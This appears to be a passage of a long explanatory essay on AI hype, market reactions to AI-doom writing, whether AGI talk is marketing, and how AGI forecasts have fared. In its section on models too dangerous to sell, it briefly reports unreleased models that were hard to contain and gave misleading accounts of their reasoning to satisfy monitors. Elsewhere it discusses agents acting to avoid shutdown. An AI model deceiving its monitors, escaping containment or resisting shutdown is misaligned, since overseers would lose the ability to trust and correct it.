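Three days after Monday's fall, Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced that he would cut its workforce by 40%, saying that AI tools had changed what it means to run a company. Block's shares rose by nearly 14% the next day. Shumer called the cuts one of the first major examples of layoffs caused by AI. The rise fits the part of Citrini's story in which each company gains by replacing its own staff, whatever happens to the economy. It is weaker evidence that AI could do the work, since investors often welcome cost cuts and a chief executive may prefer blaming AI to admitting that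 he hired too many people.

Investors kept paying for AI after the scare, and Anthropic's huge share sale came only nine months later. But sudden falls returned, including those Yardeni and Brooks described in October and November.

### What one day's fall can prove

The timing suggests that Citrini's memo contributed to the fall, but a drop of 1.66% isn't rare. If the Dow's daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, which is roughly typical, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one trading day in 20. People also publish alarming essays about AI every week. Those that come out before a quiet day on the markets are soon forgotten, so looking only at the famous case makes such essays seem to move markets more than they do. Citrini's memo gives us only one date, whereas Andrews and Farboodi compared 30 dates with thousands of random ones, and their result is still open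 to dispute.

The losses among software companies are better evidence than the fall in the Dow because the memo singled them out, but investors may already have been worried about those companies. A stronger test would compare the companies Citrini named with similar ones it didn't. If the named companies fell much further, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the day's other news. The time of publication doesn't help much because the memo came out on a Sunday, when the stock exchange was closed, and traders had a whole day to absorb other news as well.

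Even if the memo did cause the fall, it may not have changed many minds about AI. An investor who thinks the story is nonsense will still sell if they expect other people to believe it. Irigoyen's comparison with a bank run implies this, and it explains why a widely read text can have more effect than a better argument that few people have seen. Buyers can also return the next morning without anyone having changed their mind about what will happen in 2028.

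Investors wouldn't have to believe in AGI to sell software shares, either. A program that lets customers write their own accounting software would be enough to ruin a company that sells such software, even if the program couldn't run a business or make a scientific discovery.

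## Is talk of imminent AGI a form of marketing?

A frightening story about AI may knock share prices for a day, but years of warnings from inside the industry haven't stopped investors from buying AI shares. Some critics conclude that talk of imminent AGI is a kind of advertising, even when it is about danger. Their case has three parts:

- The people who say AGI is near make money if others believe them.
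- Their claims are too vague for anyone to prove wrong.
- Warnings of danger make the product look powerful and its makers look indispensable.

Some critics who call talk of imminent AGI marketing think companies exaggerate the danger on purpose. Others think the warnings work as advertising even if the speakers are sincere. Richard Seymour takes the second view in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he accepts that the researchers who warn of extinction believe what they say. Serazio (2026) also takes it in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, calling the warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not". Evidence of sincerity is a good answer to the charge of deliberate exaggeration, but it does little to rebut Seymour's and Serazio's view.

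### Who gains if people believe it

Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial interests of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. The AI Now Institute says the promise of AGI is used to excuse harms that AI causes now. Its examples include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down emissions from data centres by arguing that AI has the best chance of solving climate change.

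The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has set the terms of the whole debate. In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and posted that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Ball was dismayed that people assumed those who make the technology must know best, so hardly anyone asked where such claims came from. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators.

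An executive who profits when people believe AGI is close may still be right that it is, but the motive makes the claim weaker evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AGI is close. If an executive would say it is close 95% of the time when that is true and 90% of the time when it isn't, the announcement should raise your estimate only to about 21%. If someone with nothing to sell would say so 60% of the time when it is true and 15% of the time when it isn't, hearing it from them should raise your estimate to 50%. You therefore need other evidence to find out whether the executive is right.

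Many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks and now warn about the technology. Hinton left Google in 2023 to do so. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

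Alexander is not neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, and academics also benefit when their subject looks important. His evidence still makes it hard to believe that companies invented the fear. It supports short timelines less strongly, because a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster without expecting AGI soon.

Journalists outside the industry are also split, even at left-wing magazines critical of technology companies. Two days before Seymour's essay appeared in *Jacobin*, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

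### Claims that nobody can check

Hanna and Bender call AGI a "vague signifier". They note that Mark Zuckerberg has admitted he has no short definition of it, and that Ilya Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. The AI Now Institute traces the term to 1997, when it was used to contrast the idea of a broadly capable machine with the narrow expert systems of the time. Companies such as OpenAI adopted the term in the 2010s, and it later became central to their marketing.

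The complaint about vagueness behind the idea of deep hype is fair when applied to many of the promises that companies have made to investors. But outsiders can now check much of what companies say about their present systems. In 2025 the AI Now Institute objected that companies were basing their claims on grandly named tests such as FrontierMath, which covers only questions with definite answers. The best score on the hardest part of FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. That doesn't answer the objection, because the test is still limited to questions of that kind.

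The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is better evidence on this question, because publicity could not have made a faulty proof pass a computer check. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859, so there was no known proof to copy. An Anthropic mathematician found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude, and the community that maintains Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day.

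None of this shows whether AI will match people at everything within two years or escape their control. A company can use publicly verifiable results to lend credibility to a prediction that nobody can check, so readers have to distinguish between the two.

### Does danger sell?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". When critics accept a company's claims about what its product can do and condemn the product on that basis, they spread those claims to people who would have ignored an advertisement. A Vice podcast with Vinsel applied the idea to fears that AGI will launch nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

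Seymour argues that extinction talk hasn't hurt business because a machine that could destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely deal with your work emails. The AI Now Institute compares the warnings to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. The institute thinks the warnings also encourage an arms race, because people who believe AI is that powerful a weapon won't want China to get it first.

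Danger can also make a company look necessary. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) observes that Anthropic presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Seymour sees the same reasoning in people who build something they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. They argue that if conscientious people don't build it, somebody worse will, but every laboratory can make that argument about the others.

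Vinsel's idea explains well how an exaggerated claim can spread through its critics, but it doesn't help us judge whether a claim is exaggerated. A manufacturer who boasts about a car's top speed and a campaigner who warns about it both say that the car is fast, and it may well be too fast for the road. Vinsel's label fits critics who take their claims from the company's marketing. Some warnings about AI do rely on marketing, but others are based on things that AI systems have done, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

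Seymour also argues that the danger is exaggerated because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and the warnings mistake a pattern in its behaviour for a real cause. But a thermostat heats the room without having any goals. If an AI agent regularly acts to avoid being switched off, its operators have a problem even if "goal" is only a convenient description of what it does.

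Companies seem to prefer selling convenience in their television commercials for AI, so the commercials are poor evidence that danger sells. Serazio studied more than seventy of them and found themes of efficiency and of helping people to start businesses. Other commercials advertise AI that can organise a book club or write a child's fan letter.

Anthropic's share prospectus is harder to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that its section on risk factors ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. The length is weak evidence of marketing, because companies have to disclose risks when they sell shares, and a long list protects them if something goes wrong. The second-longest section in the comparison, at 50,400 words, came from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had noted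 beforehand that lawyers would have to find the wording. Mowshowitz thought the result played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If so, that counts against the marketing explanation, since a company that expected talk of extinction to sell shares would have little reason to play it down, but lawyers' caution would explain the restraint just as well.

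Critics also disagree about what the talk is meant to achieve politically. Alexander says the most popular theory is that companies want rules so strict that only a few large, well-connected firms can meet them. Hanna and Bender say promises of AGI help prevent regulation, and cite a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. Different companies may want different things, but if the marketing account can explain both more regulation and less, it is about as hard to refute as the promises of AGI.

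### Models too dangerous to sell

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, offers a better test of the marketing account. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some gave misleading accounts of their own reasoning, apparently to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

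The warnings have almost none of the features we would expect of a deliberate sales campaign, in which executives would speak, before a sale, about something customers could soon buy. The sources were talking about their own employers, and several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. They doubted whether the product should be sold at all. The report also came out five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to raise the price at which the company sold them. OpenAI still had a reason to welcome attention, since lawyers had been working on its own listing in September.

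The looser version of the charge, that such talk benefits AI companies, still holds. Readers of the report learned that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than anything on the market, which investors would like to hear. Mills describes one solution in which the companies would keep their best models internal and sell access to some of the models' capabilities. That might be safer, but it would also leave a few firms in control of the world's most capable AI. Still, the fact that a statement benefits a company doesn't mean that anyone made it for that reason.

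Suspicion has a precedent in OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model whose full version it withheld in February 2019, saying that people might misuse it, and released nine months later. If the models in the Axios report go on sale in 2027 with no new way of controlling them, many people will say that the alarm was publicity. They could be wrong, because employees who feared that executives would put profit first would also have predicted such a release. A long delay would be more informative, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, and holding back a finished model while rivals sold theirs would soon become expensive.

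So far the companies have offered smaller signs. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

### How reporters come to say that AGI is coming

Most people hear these claims from journalists, who rely on sources for them. In March 2025 Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* wrote that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government had told him AGI would arrive within two or three years. Kevin Roose and other well-known writers published similar warnings around the same time. The critic Max Read discussed these warnings the following month in *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025), an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

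Read objected mainly to the term "AGI". He said that no widely accepted definition of it includes a way to measure when we have reached it. People therefore picture a single moment, like Dr Frankenstein throwing the switch, when AI is being built and adopted bit by bit. He conceded that people in the industry do talk about AGI, but thought reporters should keep some distance from their sources and not borrow their vocabulary. A reporter who writes that AGI is coming helps companies raise money. At the time, OpenAI could also have loosened its ties to Microsoft by declaring that it had reached AGI, so Sam Altman stood to gain a good deal from the term.

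He argued that reporters could say AI is powerful and will make money without mentioning AGI. This is good advice, and following it doesn't make reporting less accurate. "Many people at the leading laboratories expect to automate most office work by 2028" is a claim about what those people think, which a reporter can check by asking them. A reporter who instead writes "AGI is coming by 2028" adopts their opinion and leaves out what they mean by AGI.

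Insiders are still worth interviewing, and Axios would have had no story without anonymous ones. But a reporter who depends on a few companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and readers can't check what an unnamed researcher saw. Marcus (2026) treats such a witness sensibly in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, thinks extinction by 2030 is absurd. He still defended Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well placed to describe what staff there believe. Coxon has no special authority on whether those beliefs are right, and Marcus complained that the media rarely make this distinction.

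Money from AI companies is a less convincing explanation for the coverage. Several publishers have sold OpenAI the right to use their articles. Read, who wrote for one of them, said OpenAI was offering between $1 million and $5 million for an entire archive, which he called no money at all. He estimated that his own article was worth between $5 and $50 to the company. *The New York Times*, which he called "a huge driver" of the excitement, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Klein and Roose may have believed their sources. Reporters also attract more readers by announcing that AGI is imminent than by doubting it.

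### What sceptics have to sell

Sceptics also earn money from their opinions. Hanna and Bender's article on the myth of AGI ends with a reading list that includes their own book, and Seymour's essay carries an advertisement for *Jacobin* subscriptions. Marcus and Read both publish newsletters. A writer known for saying that AI is overrated would lose readers and some pride by announcing a change of mind.

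These sums are much smaller than the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in one share sale. But the size of the industry affects a person's honesty less than how much of their income depends on their opinion. A columnist who lives on subscriptions from people who hate AI may find it harder to change sides than an engineer who could get another well-paid job within a week.

People who warn about AI from outside the companies also have a stake in the outcome. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and there would be less demand for its work if nobody were worried about AI. If we dismissed everyone with a stake, there would be hardly anyone left to consult.

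Motive can also make sceptics careless with facts. In the newsletter essay *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) promises to expose a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Tenbarge writes that Coxon reportedly spent about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most. Coxon said it was four months, and he had worked at OpenAI for more than two years before that. Marcus, who agrees with Tenbarge about extinction, was annoyed that people were spreading falsehoods about Coxon's career. A short stay would have made Coxon easier to dismiss, so sceptics had good reason to check the figure before repeating it.

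### Telling belief from sales talk

Statements people made before they had anything to sell are useful evidence. Alexander found a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he worked mainly on safety and hoped competing laboratories could be made to cooperate. These statements all but rule out the idea that he invented the danger to promote Anthropic. They don't show that his current predictions of when AGI will arrive are right, or that he has never since shaped a warning to suit the company.

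Private conversations can also be revealing, since there is no audience to impress. Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017, proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how the coalition would help them raise money and win. This is one person's memory of an old argument, and Brockman could have asked this while fully believing in AGI, since anyone who expected so large a prize would have reason to want to win it.

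Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, describes Mira Murati's testimony in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under penalty of perjury that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she didn't believe he was telling the truth. Both she and Musk now run companies that compete with OpenAI. If she is right, Altman's public statements about safety deserve less trust, but that doesn't mean his forecasts of AGI are insincere, since someone who believed AGI was close might skip a review to build it sooner.

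Acting against one's own interests is usually the best evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although it could have cost him $2 million in shares. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns part of OpenAI, which might gain from excitement about AI in general. But on the day Anthropic listed, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its offices to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI, which would hurt OpenAI too. His resignation post drew over 115 million views, and some people would give up a lot of money for that much attention, though few could have counted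 on getting it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, stayed at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he publicly agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic had no plan yet for solving the problem. This is awkward for Anthropic to hear from a senior employee about seven weeks before filing to sell shares, though a critic could say that the company allowed the admission and that it makes Anthropic look candid.

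Companies also sometimes risk losing business for a principle, but this is evidence that they believe AGI is imminent only if the principle depends on that belief. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and according to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could drive customers away. Anthropic was evidently willing to lose business over these restrictions, but surveillance doesn't require AGI, so the dispute reveals little about when the company expects to build it. Amodei's call for the industry to slow down is more relevant, but Anthropic has given up less for it. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless its competitors do. A company might set that condition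 because it sincerely fears handing the lead to someone more reckless, or because it never expected anyone to accept the offer.

Insiders' decisions to sell or keep their own shares will be harder to interpret than they seem. An executive who sells early may doubt that AGI is coming, or may only want to buy a house and hold a less risky portfolio. An executive who expects AGI to kill everyone also has no reason to hold shares for the long term. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund is a clearer case because he bet on a forecast he had already published, though he bet on AI spending rather than directly on AGI.

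## How have predictions of AGI, and of its failure, turned out?

Old forecasts are easier to judge than forecasters' motives, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. We can't yet judge the claim that AGI will arrive by 2029, but we can check what the same people predicted for dates that have now passed. We can also check past predictions that AI would stall. To be fair to both sides, we should judge each claim by the wording and date its author gave at the time.

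### Kurzweil's marks

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later. He reviewed his own record in 2010 and judged 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to assess the book's predictions. According to Holden Karnofsky's summary in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, they found about as many of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false. They marked 52% of the 2019 predictions flatly false, and the false and weakly false predictions for that year outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

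For the second round, Armstrong sent each volunteer 105 predictions in random order to mark on a five-point scale, according to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Of the 34 people who returned marks, 24 finished the list. Because the order was random, those who stopped early didn't all skip the same predictions.

Kurzweil and the volunteers disagreed partly because many of the predictions were vague. One was that a growing part of most jobs would be "the employee's own learning and skill acquisition". Kurzweil knew what he meant and could look for signs of it, but the volunteers had to guess. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the predictions for 2009, points out that wrong guesses tend to count against the forecaster. Most random statements about the future are false, so a reader who misunderstands a prediction will usually be grading a false one.

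Many of the predictions also had several parts. Armstrong called a prediction weakly true if most of it was right. Another reader, who required every part to be right, put Kurzweil's success rate at 10% to 20%, while Armstrong's marking gave more than 50%. The stricter rule suits a prediction whose parts depend on one another, but it is harsh on a paragraph with four separate claims.

None of this explains why Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did so much worse than his predictions for 2009, since he wrote both sets in the same style. The obvious explanation is that he expected change to come too fast, and the error grew larger over twenty years than over ten. One grader thought he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did better on software, which matters more for AGI.

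Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a machine would pass for a person in conversation by 2029, looks much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat by text with a person and a machine for five minutes and then say which was which. The participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil agreed to a harder test in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on the 2029 date. The rules give each judge two hours with each candidate, and a machine that can fool someone for five minutes might not fool a suspicious expert for that long.

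2029 was an extreme date for human-level AI in general when Kurzweil chose it, but several well-known forecasters now expect AGI sooner. That is to his credit, though all of these forecasts could be wrong. He also expected much of the software to come from copying the brain, so he may turn out to be right about the date but wrong about the method.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Futurists commonly get about half their predictions right. Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who hadn't become famous for forecasting well. He chose the three leading science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their published non-fiction, and picked out the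 predictions. It rated the difficulty of each from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (no trend to go on). The table covers only the unambiguous predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% |

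In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that in about fifty years somebody might run a London business from Bali. Some of Heinlein's successes were much easier, such as his prediction that nobody would have invented time travel.

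Readers soon disputed the scores. In 1949 Heinlein had written that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery). Arb took this to mean cheap flights for ordinary customers and marked it wrong. One reader thought Heinlein meant only that the technology was within reach of anyone willing to pay for it. Arb had also marked as correct a forecast that one electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. After the same reader objected, Arb changed the score to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the forecast clearly wrong. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb had to assign one based on the writer's usual time range.

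Changing a few scores wouldn't affect the totals much, and the more important dispute is over what the totals mean. Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as one would expect from thoughtful people making little effort, and that present forecasts of AGI deserve more trust because people have worked harder on them. One critic replied that professional forecasters may do worse than novelists because they have to look respectable. Another pointed out that video calls and satellites are much smaller changes than a machine that takes over scientific research. Karnofsky had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to hope the three would turn out to have a decent record.

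A score of 50% means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in public. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. These specialists were looking one year ahead and scored about the same as Clarke did looking decades ahead. They aren't necessarily worse forecasters, because anyone can raise their score by making safer predictions.

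Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, professional futurists who published *The Year 2000* in 1967, got about 45% of their forecasts right, which is about as well as Asimov did. Muehlhauser reads them as having been 90% to 95% sure of their forecasts, which would mean they were far too confident.

### *AI 2027* so far

Kokotajlo founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, to write *AI 2027*, and the organisation now grades its own scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real progress with the scenario's pace for each numerical prediction. Across all categories, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario.

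Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares the scenario's revenue figures with real ones. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a check of the scenario that *MIT Technology Review* published in December 2026. The table combines these results with the authors' own grades.

| What *AI 2027* described | What happened |
|---|---|
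| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue running at $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI got there in October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's revenue running at $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic's was about $65 billion |
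| China merges its AI projects and makes buying chips a priority in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Leading company secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff in mid-2026 | The authors think Anthropic and OpenAI are not |
| Share prices up 30% in 2026 | They were not |
| A protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington | None took place |

The SWE-bench score started at 72%, so the actual gain was only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario's predictions about hacking, coding, AI's electricity use and spending on data centres were more accurate, and *MIT Technology Review* found them largely correct. Its predictions of how governments, investors and the public would respond were the least accurate.

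They judged most of their descriptions of AI in 2025 to be on pace as well, but these are harder to grade. Some were already true in April 2025, and they admit that one long passage about how companies train models was an easy prediction. They gave themselves credit for writing that AI agents would "function more like employees" in 2025. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Sam Altman wrong for a similar claim, that agents would join the workforce that year. Programmers were giving agents whole tasks by late 2025 but most other people weren't, so a grader could defend either mark.

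The overall pace also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 concerned computing power. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75%, not 65%. In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. By then it had stopped counting the mid-2025 test scores, including the poor SWE-bench result, because they were old. Dropping them may account for part of the apparent improvement.

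A pace of 75% is impressive for a scenario that many critics considered absurd. Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction", and Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, not science. Both descriptions fit its form, but neither is a prediction that we can score. Kokotajlo also had an earlier success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post published in 2021, before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten judged that it read like a garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that verdict, is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors.

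Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has had a similar result. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of his main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two undecided, and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind. This affects his wider argument, because a lead over China is worth less if anyone can download a model almost as good.

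### How the authors changed their dates

Lifland told AXRP that the timing in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's own median when Kokotajlo began writing. The team's forecasts then moved later during 2025. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Newspapers reported the change, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of misunderstandings in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, saying that their views had moved gradually.

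The dates then moved earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder at mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, unless somebody deliberately slowed the work, they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

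The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own help accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In the scenario, AI makes algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If algorithms supply about half of all progress, as the authors assume, overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. By this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

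Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. The team listed possible reasons for the miss but couldn't settle on one. The team deserves credit for publishing such an awkward result, but a model that has just failed so badly is a weak basis for another precise date.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and Newsroom America notes that the estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's evidence, some of it staff estimates. People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR later couldn't find enough programmers willing to work without AI for another trial, which suggests the tools had become much more useful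 but makes the improvement harder to measure.

Others who have studied the scenario expect slower progress. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timeline research, had predicted that superhuman programmers would take about three times as long as the rest of the team thought. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a 26% chance that a very fast year of progress, driven by automated research, will occur by the end of 2027. These forecasts can't be graded yet, and grading them may become harder, because most of the important events in *AI 2027* take place inside a company, and real companies may stop releasing their best models.

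### Legg's even odds

In 2011 Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2028. In late 2025 he still gave even odds, but for his less demanding "Minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after that. In November 2026, according to the news site Digg, he raised his estimate for Minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%.

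Legg's 65% is not far from the odds he gave for the same date in 2011, but it reflects a large change in how close he thinks AGI is, based on what the models can now do. Without new evidence, his odds should have fallen as the years passed without AGI. Suppose that in 2011 he had spread his 50% evenly over the years from 2012 to 2027. By late November 2026, nearly all of those years had passed, and on that basis alone the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 would have fallen to about 6%.

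We can't yet say whether the 2011 forecast was good. A 50% forecast can't be badly wrong either way, and the wording has changed since, so not everyone may agree that the arrival of Minimal AGI fulfils the original claim. Still, Legg named a date that most researchers then considered much too early, and unlike most AGI forecasts, his remains plausible with about a year to go.

### The sceptics' record

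In August 2024 the researchers David Gray Widder and Mar Hicks wrote that the hype bubble around generative AI was slowly deflating. If they meant the boom in spending and sales, they were wrong, as Nvidia's and Anthropic's later sales show. A crash could still come, and it would support their warnings about waste and lasting harm, but it wouldn't mean the boom was ending in 2024.

A year later OpenAI released GPT-5, and many commentators took it as evidence that progress had stalled. Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, agreed that there had been no very large jump. He had thought that AI might by then succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. METR found that GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks that take a person a little over two hours.

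Critics were right that GPT-5 fell short of what OpenAI had led them to expect, but anyone who compared it with the models of a year earlier would have seen progress speeding up. Greenblatt calculated that the length of task AI could manage had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. At the older rate, the length grows a little more than threefold in a year, and at the newer rate about six and a half times.

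Sceptics have done worst when they named something they thought AI couldn't do. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon make major advances in mathematics, and Todd reports that Marcus dismissed this as "pure fantasy". By September 2026 the best model had nearly full marks on the hardest part of FrontierMath, and AI had solved every problem in it at least once. That month OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions chosen in 2000. In November Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

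Mathematics was an unusually good subject for AI because computers can check proofs, so a model can practise endlessly and have its work marked reliably. A sceptic could have predicted in 2025 that AI would do well wherever a computer can check the answer and struggle elsewhere. That would have been a much better prediction than saying AI would never have new ideas.

Sceptics have a better record when they doubt executives' deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and four of them had failed. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei had expected it to be writing 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk had expected an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Altman's forecast about agents also failed. The forecast that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad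 by 2025.

The website chooses the most prominent predictions, so a score of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. The misses also vary widely in size. Amodei was only months early for programmers at the leading laboratories, whereas hospitals still employ radiologists years after Hinton's date. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests expecting something in six to 18 months when the head of an AI company says it will happen in six.

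Rodney Brooks's predictions are easier to check than those of most other AI sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run until 2050. He began marking them a year later in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) and promised to do so annually. Dated predictions can be publicly proved wrong, unlike a general claim that AI is overhyped.

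### What experts and forecasters expected

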